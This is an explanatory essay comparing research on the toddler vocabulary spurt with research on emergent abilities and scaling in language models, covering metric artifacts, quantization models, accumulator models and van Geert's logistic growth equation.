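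The number of spurts also depends on how heavily the data are smoothed. With lighter smoothing, the average rose from 3.0 to 6.5, and one child had 15. Days missing from a diary were also counted as days without new words, which could make a gap in the diary look like a lull followed by a burst.

The average curve for the 20 children had two spurts and resembled none of their individual curves. So a graph of average vocabulary by age is poor evidence about whether any one child's learning changed suddenly.

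### What checklists and word counts miss

Unlike a diary, a checklist has a fixed set of words, so it misses any others a child knows. *A mathematical insight into the size of infant vocabularies* (Mayor and Plunkett, 2009) estimates how many words the longer American CDI form misses. Some of the missing words are particular to one child, such as the car parts that a mechanic's child might know. Others are common words that the list happens to omit.

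They estimate that a child who knows 90% of the words on the checklist, or about 610, actually knows about three times as many. This estimate is rough because they based part of the correction on a diary of one boy. The checklist is fairly accurate for small vocabularies, so its limited length can't explain a speed-up at 50 words. But it could explain why word learning sometimes seems to slow down after a spurt. A child who is still learning faster every month will appear to level off once most of the list is ticked, which makes the earlier rise look more like a separate burst.

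Diaries and checklists of spoken words miss words that a child understands but doesn't say. A burst of new entries may therefore come from better pronunciation or recall, even if the child is learning word meanings no faster than before.

### How scoring can create an emergent ability

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a version of this critique for language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many emergent abilities appear because researchers score answers with all-or-nothing metrics. The models may be improving steadily while the scores don't show it.

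Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and an exact match requires every digit to be right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is p^10.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

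Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes, on average, three of the five wrong digits in a ten-digit answer, but the exact-match score only reaches 11%. Raising it further to 0.95 removes another one and a half wrong digits, and the score rises by 49 points. On a graph of exact matches, the model seems to make almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly learn to add. The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires getting many steps right.

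Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. If the loss on each piece of the answer falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting that piece right, e^(−loss), rises smoothly too. The sharp rise comes from raising that probability to the power of the number of pieces, which gives the chance of getting the whole answer right. They acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, since a mistake in carrying a digit can make the next digit wrong. That changes the exact percentages, but a long answer will usually still be much harder to get completely right than a short one.

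Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a 0.1% chance of an exact match on each question will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, just like a model that can't add at all. On a test of 10,000 questions, the better model would get about ten right on average.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets full marks for a question if it gives the right option more probability than any other, and nothing if the right option comes a close second. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simple formula for this. Suppose a hidden score rises with model size s as

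z = a log s + b

and the model passes once z is above a pass mark. The result then jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular size, although z has no jump. A whole test would still improve gradually if its questions had different pass marks. For the total score to jump, many questions have to cross at about the same size.

### The experiments on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer was four or five digits long, the share of exact matches rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many pieces of text someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. On this metric, called token edit distance, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the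 smallest models scored above chance on exact matches.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of cases that Jason Wei had marked by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. This supports the argument, but less strongly if those two metrics are very common in BIG-Bench, because they would then account for many of the cases even if the jumps were real.

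"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" replaced multiple-choice marking with the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

In their last experiment, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to do the task. This shows that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model came about that way.

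Schaeffer told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. That goes further than the paper, which says that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

### Is partial credit the right measure?

Wei, lead author on the 2022 paper about emergent abilities, replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that we often want complete success. If you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it's still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

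*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) makes a similar point about token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

All-or-nothing scoring is clearly right for deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic, but it is less useful for finding out whether the model is making progress. A model that gets nine digits out of ten right is closer to adding correctly than one that writes random digits, even if neither is reliable enough to use. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict when exact matches will start to rise, but in the post Wei hadn't seen substantial evidence that one could.

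Researchers also often choose the metric after they have seen the results, an objection Schaeffer and colleagues raise against claims of emergence. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, which gives nearly 90,000 combinations, and some will show a jump by chance. But a sceptic choosing from the same metrics can probably find one that shows smooth improvement.

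The choice of cutoff or graph axis can also affect whether progress looks sudden. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench analysis counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. This score is the total improvement divided by the median change from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues also object that some of the smooth-looking arithmetic graphs use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 1% to 10%.

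### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Some jumps remain after switching from an all-or-nothing metric to a smooth one, so the metric can't explain them all. In Wei's post, the loss on a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet has a large kink as models get bigger. In Baherwani and colleagues' repeated-pattern task, described earlier, the probability of the right answer jumps during a single training run.

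Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved copies during training, and tested those copies on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved.

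Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions using the probability of the right answer, and the turning point stayed where it was. Scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the curve has a bend rather than a vertical jump. Still, someone who extended the flat part of the line would have predicted no improvement.

The Brier score gave a less clear result, since it was already improving before the bend. Du and colleagues point out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option a 25% probability scores 0.75 because it is less confident, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. This also weakens the LaMDA result, because some of the smooth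 improvement could have come from better-judged confidence.

### The role of luck

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that sets things like a model's starting values. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

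At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on luck.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a smooth metric, the loss on whichever digit was hardest for the model. So the scoring didn't create the split. They also found one change that really was abrupt. No model below a certain size could do the task, but as soon as models reached that size, some runs did very well. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

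They found the same pattern in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it, then retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%. The copies also formed separate groups by their loss on the exam questions, but not by their training loss. Training 80 large models would be far too expensive, but resetting part of a finished model is artificial, and the results may not match what happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

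Surveys of many models have a different weakness. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests. This is good evidence that models do not all acquire these abilities at the same size. But the models differed in design and training data. If each family jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still look gradual, just as the average of 20 toddlers hid each child's own pattern.

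### What a smooth average can hide

Training loss is an average over a huge number of predictions of very different kinds. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each in a single jump, at times spread evenly over training. Each jump would account for only a thousandth of the total improvement, so the loss would appear to fall smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory of this kind by Michaud and colleagues (2023), in which models learn common skills early and rare ones late.

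There is some evidence for it. The same review describes how Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples whose loss fell in similar ways. Some groups improved abruptly at a point in training when nothing unusual was happening to the overall loss. So a smooth metric can also be misleading if it combines too many things.

Conversely, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that many attention heads can gradually start to behave like induction heads, and that their contributions add up to a sharp improvement in the whole model.

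By late 2026 the dispute was no longer about whether emergent abilities exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November, says that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

Berti and colleagues follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argue that a graph of test scores, whether smooth or abrupt, can't establish whether an ability is emergent. On their view, an ability is emergent only if researchers can find a new mechanism inside the model that explains it. This standard is sensible, but it changes the question, because an ability with no identifiable new mechanism could still take everyone by surprise.

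### Thresholds on a rate and on an answer

According to critiques of both the vocabulary spurt and emergent abilities, the apparent jump comes from a threshold, but the thresholds apply to different things. In the child studies, the threshold applies to a rate, such as 10 words in two weeks. The diaries recorded the gradual speeding up. The mistake was to treat the day a child crossed the threshold as the day something changed, and anyone with the daily counts can correct it.

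An exact-match test applies the threshold to each answer, so its scores leave out partial progress. More scores from the same models may help, as they did when Schaeffer and colleagues added test questions. Otherwise, a researcher has to score the models' answers or probabilities in a different way.

A vocabulary count also adds up words separately, so a child who can say 9 out of 10 words has a vocabulary of 9. Exact-match scoring counts an answer only if every part is right, so a model that gets each digit of a 10-digit answer right 90% of the time gets only 35% of its sums right. This is why steady progress can look like a steep curve under exact-match scoring, but usually not in a word count.

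Each word has a threshold, because it counts only once the child says it. But different words cross that threshold on different days, so the total still grows fairly smoothly unless one improvement lets the child say many new words at once, as may have happened to the German girl in Elsen's study.

Ganger and Brent's test could also work for language models if researchers applied it to copies of a model saved at short intervals during a single training run. The four GPT-3 models would be too few, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass close to four points whether or not there is a break.

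## The view that steady learning speeds up because most items are hard

A graph of a child's total vocabulary shows only when the child first said each word. If the child says few words for the first time early on and many later, vocabulary growth speeds up even if the child is no better at learning than before. McMurray argued in 2007 that this is enough to explain why toddlers' vocabulary growth speeds up, without a naming insight or any other trigger.

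### Ten thousand words at a constant pace

McMurray used a simple accumulator model. It assumes that children learn many words in parallel, and that there are fewer easy words than hard ones. The main simulation works like this:

1. There are 10,000 words. Each has its own threshold, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 4,000 points and a standard deviation of about 1,340.
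2. Every word gains one point at every time step.
3. The learner knows a word once its points reach its threshold.

A word with a threshold of 1,500 therefore takes 1,500 steps to learn, and the learner never gets any better or worse. To the nearest ten, the bell curve gives these totals:

| Time step | Words learned in the past 1,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 | 130 |
| 2,000 | 550 | 680 |
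| 3,000 | 1,600 | 2,280 |
| 4,000 | 2,720 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,720 | 7,720 |
| 6,000 | 1,600 | 9,320 |

The learner picks up about 680 words in the first 2,000 steps and about 4,320 in the next 2,000, more than six times as many. The rate of learning at any moment is the number of words whose thresholds lie at that point, so growth speeds up while the bell curve is rising and slows down after the peak. Other distributions also make growth speed up, as long as each stretch of learning time contains more thresholds than the one before. McMurray found that growth still sped up when every word learned made the remaining words harder.

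In the simulation, the learner speeds up as its vocabulary grows, but each extra word adds less to the rate of learning than the one before. There is no inflection point, so the learner would fail Ganger and Brent's test for a vocabulary spurt in the strict sense. That counts in the model's favour, since most of the children they tested failed it too, and McMurray accepts their finding that the speed-up is continuous.

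The argument for a bell curve is weaker. Many things make a word hard, including its rarity, sounds and grammar, and the situations in which people use it. Adding up many independent influences tends to produce a bell curve, but these influences aren't independent, since common words are often short. Also, even when adding up influences gives a good bell curve near the middle, the extremes can have quite a different shape, and the 300 words of a typical two-year-old would be only the easiest 3% of the 10,000.

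### Why word frequency alone gives a straight line

McMurray also ran the model on real language, using the 2,000 most frequent English words in speech to children and in speech to adults. A word's difficulty depended on the logarithm of its frequency. Learning sped up again, growing faster early on with speech to children and faster later with speech to adults. It sped up even when all words had the same threshold and only one word gained a point at each step, drawn at random with chances based on log frequency. McMurray concluded that word frequencies alone could produce the acceleration.

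Mayor and Plunkett (2010), in *Vocabulary Spurt*, showed that this result depends on the logarithm. They started from Zipf's law, which holds roughly for most large samples of language. It says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. In symbols,

f = C / r

where f is how often the child hears the word, r is its rank and C is a constant. If the child has to hear any word K times to learn it, the time this takes is

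T = K / f = (K / C) × r

Learning time is proportional to rank. By time t, the child has learned every word whose learning time is t or less. This comes to (C / K) × t words, so vocabulary grows at a constant rate.

For example, suppose a child hears the most common word 1,000 times a day and needs 1,000 exposures to learn any word. The 10th most common word comes up 100 times a day, so it takes 10 days to learn. The 100th comes up 10 times a day, so it takes 100 days. The child learns one new word a day throughout. A quicker child who needed 500 exposures would learn two a day, also at a constant rate.

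Most words are hard in this example too, but that isn't enough to make learning speed up. Learning speeds up only if more words take 90 to 100 days to learn than take 0 to 10, and here ten words fall in each range.

Logarithms change the result because they shrink the gap between common words and rare ones. If learning time depends on the logarithm of rank, going from 100 words to 1,000 takes no longer than going from 10 to 100. Logarithms also shrink the gap in the random draws. If one word occurs 100,000 times in a sample of speech and another occurs 100 times, a child would hear the first 1,000 times as often, but the logarithms are 5 and 2, so it gets only two and a half times as many points. Mayor and Plunkett object that using logarithms this way has no psychological basis. It also fails for very rare words, whose logarithms can be negative, because a word can't have a negative chance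 of being drawn.

They then tried raw word frequencies from 27 combined collections of parents talking to children, which contained 2.6 million words, about 24,000 of them different. The simulated vocabulary grew fastest at the start, slowed down after about 100 words and then grew at a constant rate, which is nearly the opposite of how toddlers' vocabularies grow.

### Do common words need more exposures?

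Mayor and Plunkett disagree with McMurray only about K, the number of exposures a word needs. They assume K is the same for every word, while McMurray, by using logarithms, in effect assumes that common words need more exposures than rare ones.

Differences in difficulty alone don't make learning speed up. Suppose half of all words need 10 exposures and the other half need 1,000, and both halves have the same mix of common and rare words. By the argument above, the number of words learned from each half grows linearly, so the total does too. The same is true of any mixture of easy and hard words, as long as difficulty is unrelated to frequency.

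If difficulty depends on frequency, the result can change. Suppose a word that is 100 times as common as another needs 10 times as many exposures. The child then learns it in a tenth of the time rather than a hundredth. Learning time grows with the square root of a word's frequency rank, so a child with twice as much experience knows four times as many words.

Something like this is plausible for toddlers. "The" and "of" are among the most common words in English, but toddlers usually say "ball" and "dog" long before either. The tenth "the" in a minute probably teaches a child very little. Mayor and Plunkett agree that frequency is an unreliable guide to how hard a word is, but they doubt that other properties of words produce the speed-up. They cite a review of picture-naming studies, in which word length made a significant difference in 3 studies and no significant difference in 9. This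 is fairly indirect evidence about toddlers, and the German girl in Elsen's diary clearly avoided some words because of their sounds.

Mayor and Plunkett also considered whether memories of a word might grow stronger after the child hears it, for instance during sleep. They concluded that this wouldn't produce a speed-up, but on their own assumptions it could. If every memory kept growing stronger in proportion to its age, doubling the time would quadruple the evidence for each word, and the child would know four times as many words. If memories stopped strengthening after a few days, though, vocabulary would soon go back to growing at a steady rate. So their conclusion is probably right for a speed-up that lasts months.

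Their own explanation is that children become better at learning from each exposure. In their simulation, a child hears 10,000 words a day, and the chance of learning a word from one exposure rises with the cube of the time elapsed. Vocabulary grows slowly at first and then quickly, so an improving learner could produce the toddler pattern. But the speed-up follows directly from their assumption that the chance of learning rises this way.

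The mathematics of both arguments is sound, but neither simulation shows how many exposures real children need. To find out, researchers would have to measure how that number varies with a word's frequency and the child's age.

### Bilingual infants

Children who hear two languages offer a useful test because the same child can have heard a lot of one language and little of the other. Gómez Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants*, followed 45 infants between 16 and 30 months who were learning English, French or both. They measured spoken vocabulary 617 times, or nearly 14 times per infant on average. They counted the words in each language, the total across both languages, and the number of concepts for which a child had a word in either language.

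They identified spurts by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to each infant's vocabulary. They took the curve's midpoint as the timing of the spurt and its slope as the steepness. By this method, 76% of the infants had a spurt in at least one kind of vocabulary.

This is far more than the 13% that Ganger and Brent found, but the two results don't conflict. Ganger and Brent fitted their logistic curve to the rate of learning, not to vocabulary itself. When total vocabulary V follows a logistic curve, its rate of growth is

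rate = bV(1 − V / M)

where b is a constant and M is the level at which the curve flattens out. That is a quadratic in V, which is exactly the kind of curve Ganger and Brent used for a child without a spurt. A child could fit the logistic curve perfectly and still have no inflection point in their sense. So the 76% is evidence of spurts in the weaker sense only. Bilingual infants also had more kinds of vocabulary in which to show one.

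Infants who heard more of a language had an earlier spurt in it, and bilingual infants were less likely to show a spurt in their weaker language than in their stronger one. This would be odd if the insight that things have names fully explained the spurt, because a child who has that insight in French presumably has it in English too. But a defender of this explanation could reply that the child still has to hear the English names.

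Infants who heard the two languages about equally also had later and less steep spurts in their combined vocabulary than infants who heard mostly or only one language. Steady accumulation can explain this if vocabulary growth in each language speeds up as the child hears more of that language. Suppose the number of words a child knows in a language is proportional to the square of the time spent hearing it, and a child who hears only one language knows 100 words. A child who splits the same time 90 to 10 would know 81 + 1 = 82 words, and one who splits it equally would know 25 + 25 = 50. If vocabulary were simply proportional to listening time, all three would know 100.

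Gómez Díaz and colleagues conclude that accumulator models fit their results better than theories based on a cognitive change. That seems right if the change is a single insight that applies to all languages at once. But the results would look much the same if children learned more from each exposure as their experience of a language grew, and Frank's work on larger datasets supports that explanation over constant accumulation.

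### The quantization model of scaling

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of language models that closely resembles an accumulator model of word learning. The theory is meant to explain how loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities arrive suddenly.

They assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be knowing a fact or continuing a list of numbers. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The last assumption is that the frequencies follow a power law:

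p = A / k^(1+α)

Here p is the share of predictions that need the skill of rank k, A is a constant and α is a positive number. Setting α to 0 would give Zipf's law, in which the frequency exponent, 1+α, is exactly 1.

Suppose a model has enough parameters for all the skills it meets, and learns a skill once its training text contains a certain number of examples, τ. In a text with D predictions, the skill of rank k comes up D × p times. The last skill the model learns, with rank n, is the one that comes up exactly τ times:

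D × A / n^(1+α) = τ

n = (A × D / τ)^(1/(1+α))

The number of skills learned therefore grows as D to the power 1/(1+α). As the frequency exponent approaches 1, this power also approaches 1, and the number of skills becomes proportional to the amount of text. This is Mayor and Plunkett's straight line, with τ examples in place of K exposures. (With an exponent of exactly 1, the list of skills has to be finite, because the frequencies of an endless list would add up to infinity.)

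The loss above its floor comes from the skills the model still lacks. Their frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α, or to 1/D^(α/(1+α)). This has the same form as the scaling law for training text, with β equal to α/(1+α). The table shows the effect of ten times as much text at different exponents.

| Frequency exponent (1+α) | Number of skills is multiplied by | Loss above the floor falls by |
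|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 1.4 | 5.2 | 48% |
| 1.083 | 8.4 | 16% |
| 1.01 | 9.8 | 2% |

With an exponent of 1.083, close to what Michaud and colleagues infer for real language models, a model whose loss above the floor fell by 16% would have more than eight times as many skills. Most of the new skills are rare, so each one hardly changes the average loss, though it may still be important.

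In this model, growth in the number of skills never speeds up. The number grows at most in proportion to the amount of text, and more slowly at any exponent above 1. Growth would still appear to speed up on a graph that gives each tenfold increase in text the same width.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where developers run out of new text. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of unique text.

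### Testing the theory on puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 puzzles designed to fit it. Each puzzle was like Baherwani and colleagues' task with zeros and ones, and depended on three digits out of 100. Extra digits indicated which puzzle to solve, and the frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law with an exponent of 1.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times for different puzzles, and the average loss fell smoothly. When they varied the exponent and the amount of data, the number of puzzles learned grew roughly in line with the formula.

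Under the theory, a puzzle 100 times rarer should take 100 times as long to learn, but the measured relationship implies only about 42 times as long. The networks evidently needed fewer examples to learn rarer puzzles, less than half as many for a puzzle 100 times rarer.

This matters for the argument about toddlers because Mayor and Plunkett assume that every word needs the same number of exposures. If the same relationship held for words that follow Zipf's law, a child with twice as much experience would know about 2.4 times as many words, a mild speed-up without any improvement in the child's method of learning. Small networks solving puzzles are a poor guide to how children learn, but even for a very simple learner, we can't assume that every item needs the same number of exposures.

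### Testing it on language

The evidence from real language was weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million pieces of text. On some pieces the loss dropped at a single model size, as the theory implies for text that takes one skill to predict. On most pieces it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these pieces draws on many skills, but acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual.

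They also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 predictions that the smallest model got right with high confidence, and grouped together those that seemed to use the same parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory, but this isn't a demanding test. On the puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

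Later papers have criticised the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts well how loss falls as models get bigger, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the theory treats skills as independent, and that the groups researchers find often don't match anything a person would recognise as a skill.

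The largest test so far supports the central idea that many separate gains can add up to a smooth curve. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion pieces of text. They tracked the loss on individual pieces of text, each in its own context. The loss on a piece typically stayed high, dropped within a limited part of training and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each piece's loss and took the midpoint of the drop as its learning time.

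Then they gave every piece the same average drop and kept only the differences in learning time. This was enough to reproduce how quickly the overall loss fell, whether plotted against training steps, amount of text or model size. This has to work fairly well if the drops are short compared with the whole run, so the more important finding is that they are short. A good fit to an S-shaped curve isn't enough to show that the drops are short, because such a curve can also fit a slow, gradual decline.

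An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that learning times matter. They used one training run to identify text samples containing many pieces that a model would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then made those samples more common during that part of training. The loss on separate test text fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

The distribution of learning times is the same kind of graph as McMurray's bell curve, except that Wang and colleagues measured theirs. It slopes the other way, with many pieces learned early and fewer and fewer later on. This doesn't mean that the models learned fewer skills over time, because Wang and colleagues count every occurrence of a pattern separately, and one common pattern may count thousands of times. If researchers counted a toddler's words like this, learning "no" would add far more to the total than learning "giraffe",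 and progress would seem to slow down even if the child learned one new word every day.

### Breakthroughs hidden inside the loss

Looking at one piece of text at a time can still hide sudden gains if a single prediction depends on several skills. In 358 + 267, for example, getting the tens digit right requires both adding 5 and 6 and carrying a 1 from the units.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate such skills. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once, and the researchers calculated how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each example. They then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways along the same direction. This can separate two skills that depend on different directions, even when both affect the same prediction.

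One test of the new method used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves picked out the different digits of the answer, but not carrying. Only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from the new method. The model evidently learned carrying separately, although no ordinary loss curve showed it.

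About 35% of the groups found by the new method had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve speeds up the most. Every curve has such a moment, just as every child has a spurt under Ninio's definition. The 35% figure therefore shows that some groups changed late, but not how abruptly. The graphs in the paper do show some sharp drops.

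They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and found groups that matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method needs a lot of computation and copies of the model saved at short intervals during training, so they used it only on small models. It also finds skills after the model has learned them, so it is less useful as a warning.

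### When one skill depends on another

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) confirmed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that sharp drops in the loss on 64 individual zeros-and-ones puzzles add up to a smooth curve. The fall in the combined loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall for a typical puzzle. As expected, the network tended to learn the more frequent puzzles first.

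They also added difficulty to the theory, so a skill takes longer to learn if it is hard and less time if it is often useful, as T = K / f implies for words. But a skill's difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. A network that can square a number, for example, can work out x⁸ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning to compute x⁸ directly.

In a further experiment, some puzzles used the answer to a simpler puzzle as one of their steps. When the harder puzzles came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they came up five times as often, it learned most of the harder ones first, apparently by finding a way to solve them directly. Whether earlier skills help with later ones therefore depends partly on how often each comes up in training. When they do help, a skill can need fewer examples as learning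 goes on, which neither Mayor and Plunkett's straight line nor the original quantization model accounts for.

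## The view that learning feeds on itself

A toddler who knows 100 words may find the next one easier to learn than a toddler who knows 10. If so, the words already learned speed up later learning, and no new ability has to appear. Psychologists call this effect leverage.

In McMurray's accumulator model, the learner never improves, and growth speeds up only because more and more words get close to being learned. If known words help a child learn new ones, the learner does improve, and this could explain why children speed up if the help is large enough.

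### Growth with a limit

*A Dynamic Systems Model of Cognitive and Language Growth* (van Geert, 1991) gives the classic mathematical version of this view. It borrows an equation that biologists use for animal populations. A few flies in a cage produce more flies, which produce still more, until food and space run short. In the same way, the words a child knows help the child learn others, until time, attention or suitable words run short.

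The equation is

L_next = L × (1 + r × (K − L) / K)

where

- L is the current level, such as the number of words a child knows,
- L_next is the level one step later,
- r is the growth rate, or how much each known word adds per step while there is plenty of room to grow,
- K is the carrying capacity, the highest level the child can keep up with the resources available.

K covers everything that limits vocabulary, including the child's memory, the parents' help and how many words the child can understand. Van Geert calls K − L the unutilised capacity for growth. The length of a step is the feedback delay, the time the present vocabulary takes to affect the later one.

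For Keren, the girl whose mother kept a diary of her words, van Geert used a K of 350 words, an r of 0.71 and a delay of two weeks. Suppose she knows one word in week 1. Two weeks later she knows 1 × (1 + 0.71 × 349/350), or about 1.7 words. The next steps give 2.9, 5.0 and 8.4. (Fractions of a word do no harm here.) Carrying on gives these totals:

| Week | Total words | Words gained in the past four weeks |
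|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 13 | 24 | 16 |
| 17 | 65 | 41 |
| 21 | 154 | 89 |
| 25 | 274 | 120 |
| 29 | 338 | 64 |

The rule is the same at every step. Growth speeds up at first because each step multiplies a larger L, and it levels off because K − L shrinks. Growth is fastest when L is half of K, or 175 words.

Like the logistic curves for the bilingual infants, this is a spurt only in the weaker sense, and a child who followed the equation exactly would fail Ganger and Brent's test. That is consistent with van Geert's argument that gradual growth can look like a jump to a new stage if r is high enough.

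If L starts at 0 in this equation, it stays at 0, so the first word has to come from somewhere else.

### How well the equation fits

Van Geert first tried a model of growth without any limit. This model matched Keren's vocabulary until about week 27, but by the sixteenth month of learning she would have had to pick up 17 words a minute, day and night. Adding a limit but no delay gave too many words in the first half of the record and too few in the second. A two-week delay fit her vocabulary better than a one-week delay.

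The fit is looser than it sounds. The calculation in the table gives 316 words in week 27, when Keren had 227. Starting the curve from one word in week 5 instead gives 215 words in week 27 and about 327 in week 32, much closer to her 227 and 335. So the starting point is a fourth number to adjust, along with r, K and the delay.

Van Geert also estimated K from the data. He chose 350 because Keren's vocabulary was levelling off near there, so the model didn't predict that plateau. The best fit came from splitting the record into two periods of growth. The first levels off at about 25 words around week 12, and the second starts from there with its own growth rate and delay.

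The equation can also produce very different curves. With r below 1, it gives the S-shape in the table. With r between 1 and 2, it overshoots K and then settles. If K is 100 and r is 1.9, for example, a level of 60 is followed by about 106 and then 94. Above 2, the level keeps swinging up and down, and above 2.57 the swings become irregular. Because the model can describe smooth and erratic learners equally well, it is hard to refute with a curve that someone has already seen. A better test would be to fit it to the first half of a child's diary and predict the second half.

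Van Geert acknowledged that thorough testing of such models on real development "is still to be done".

### Skills that help or hinder each other

Most of van Geert's paper is about what happens when several things grow at once. A grower is anything that follows the equation, such as a vocabulary or the use of a grammatical rule. Two growers are connected when the level of one changes the r or K of the other.

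Suppose a second skill's growth rate starts close to zero and rises as a first skill improves. The second skill stays near its starting level for a long time and then shoots up. Someone who measured only the second skill would probably look for a trigger, but the first skill may have been growing gradually all along.

A grower can also raise its own K. Parents tend to use harder words and longer sentences as their child improves, which gives the child more to learn from. In van Geert's simulations, this worked well when the parents' response was moderate. If they responded too weakly, K stayed only just ahead of the child and both got stuck at a low level. If they responded too strongly, their help swung between extremes.

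Other growers compete with each other. Keren's word learning slowed just as she began to put words together, perhaps because both drew on the same limited attention. Corrigan (1983) recorded vocabulary and the length of the longest utterance in three children between 10 and 27 months old, and both grew in uneven steps. Van Geert later reproduced this kind of growth with a simulation in which attention shifts between words and grammar.

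However, that simulation needs at least eight starting values and constants, and connected growers can be extremely sensitive to them. In one simulation of two competing strategies, both survived when the first had a starting level of 0.0125, but the second died out when that level was 0.0126. No one can measure a child that precisely, so even if the model were correct, it might not predict what a particular child will do.

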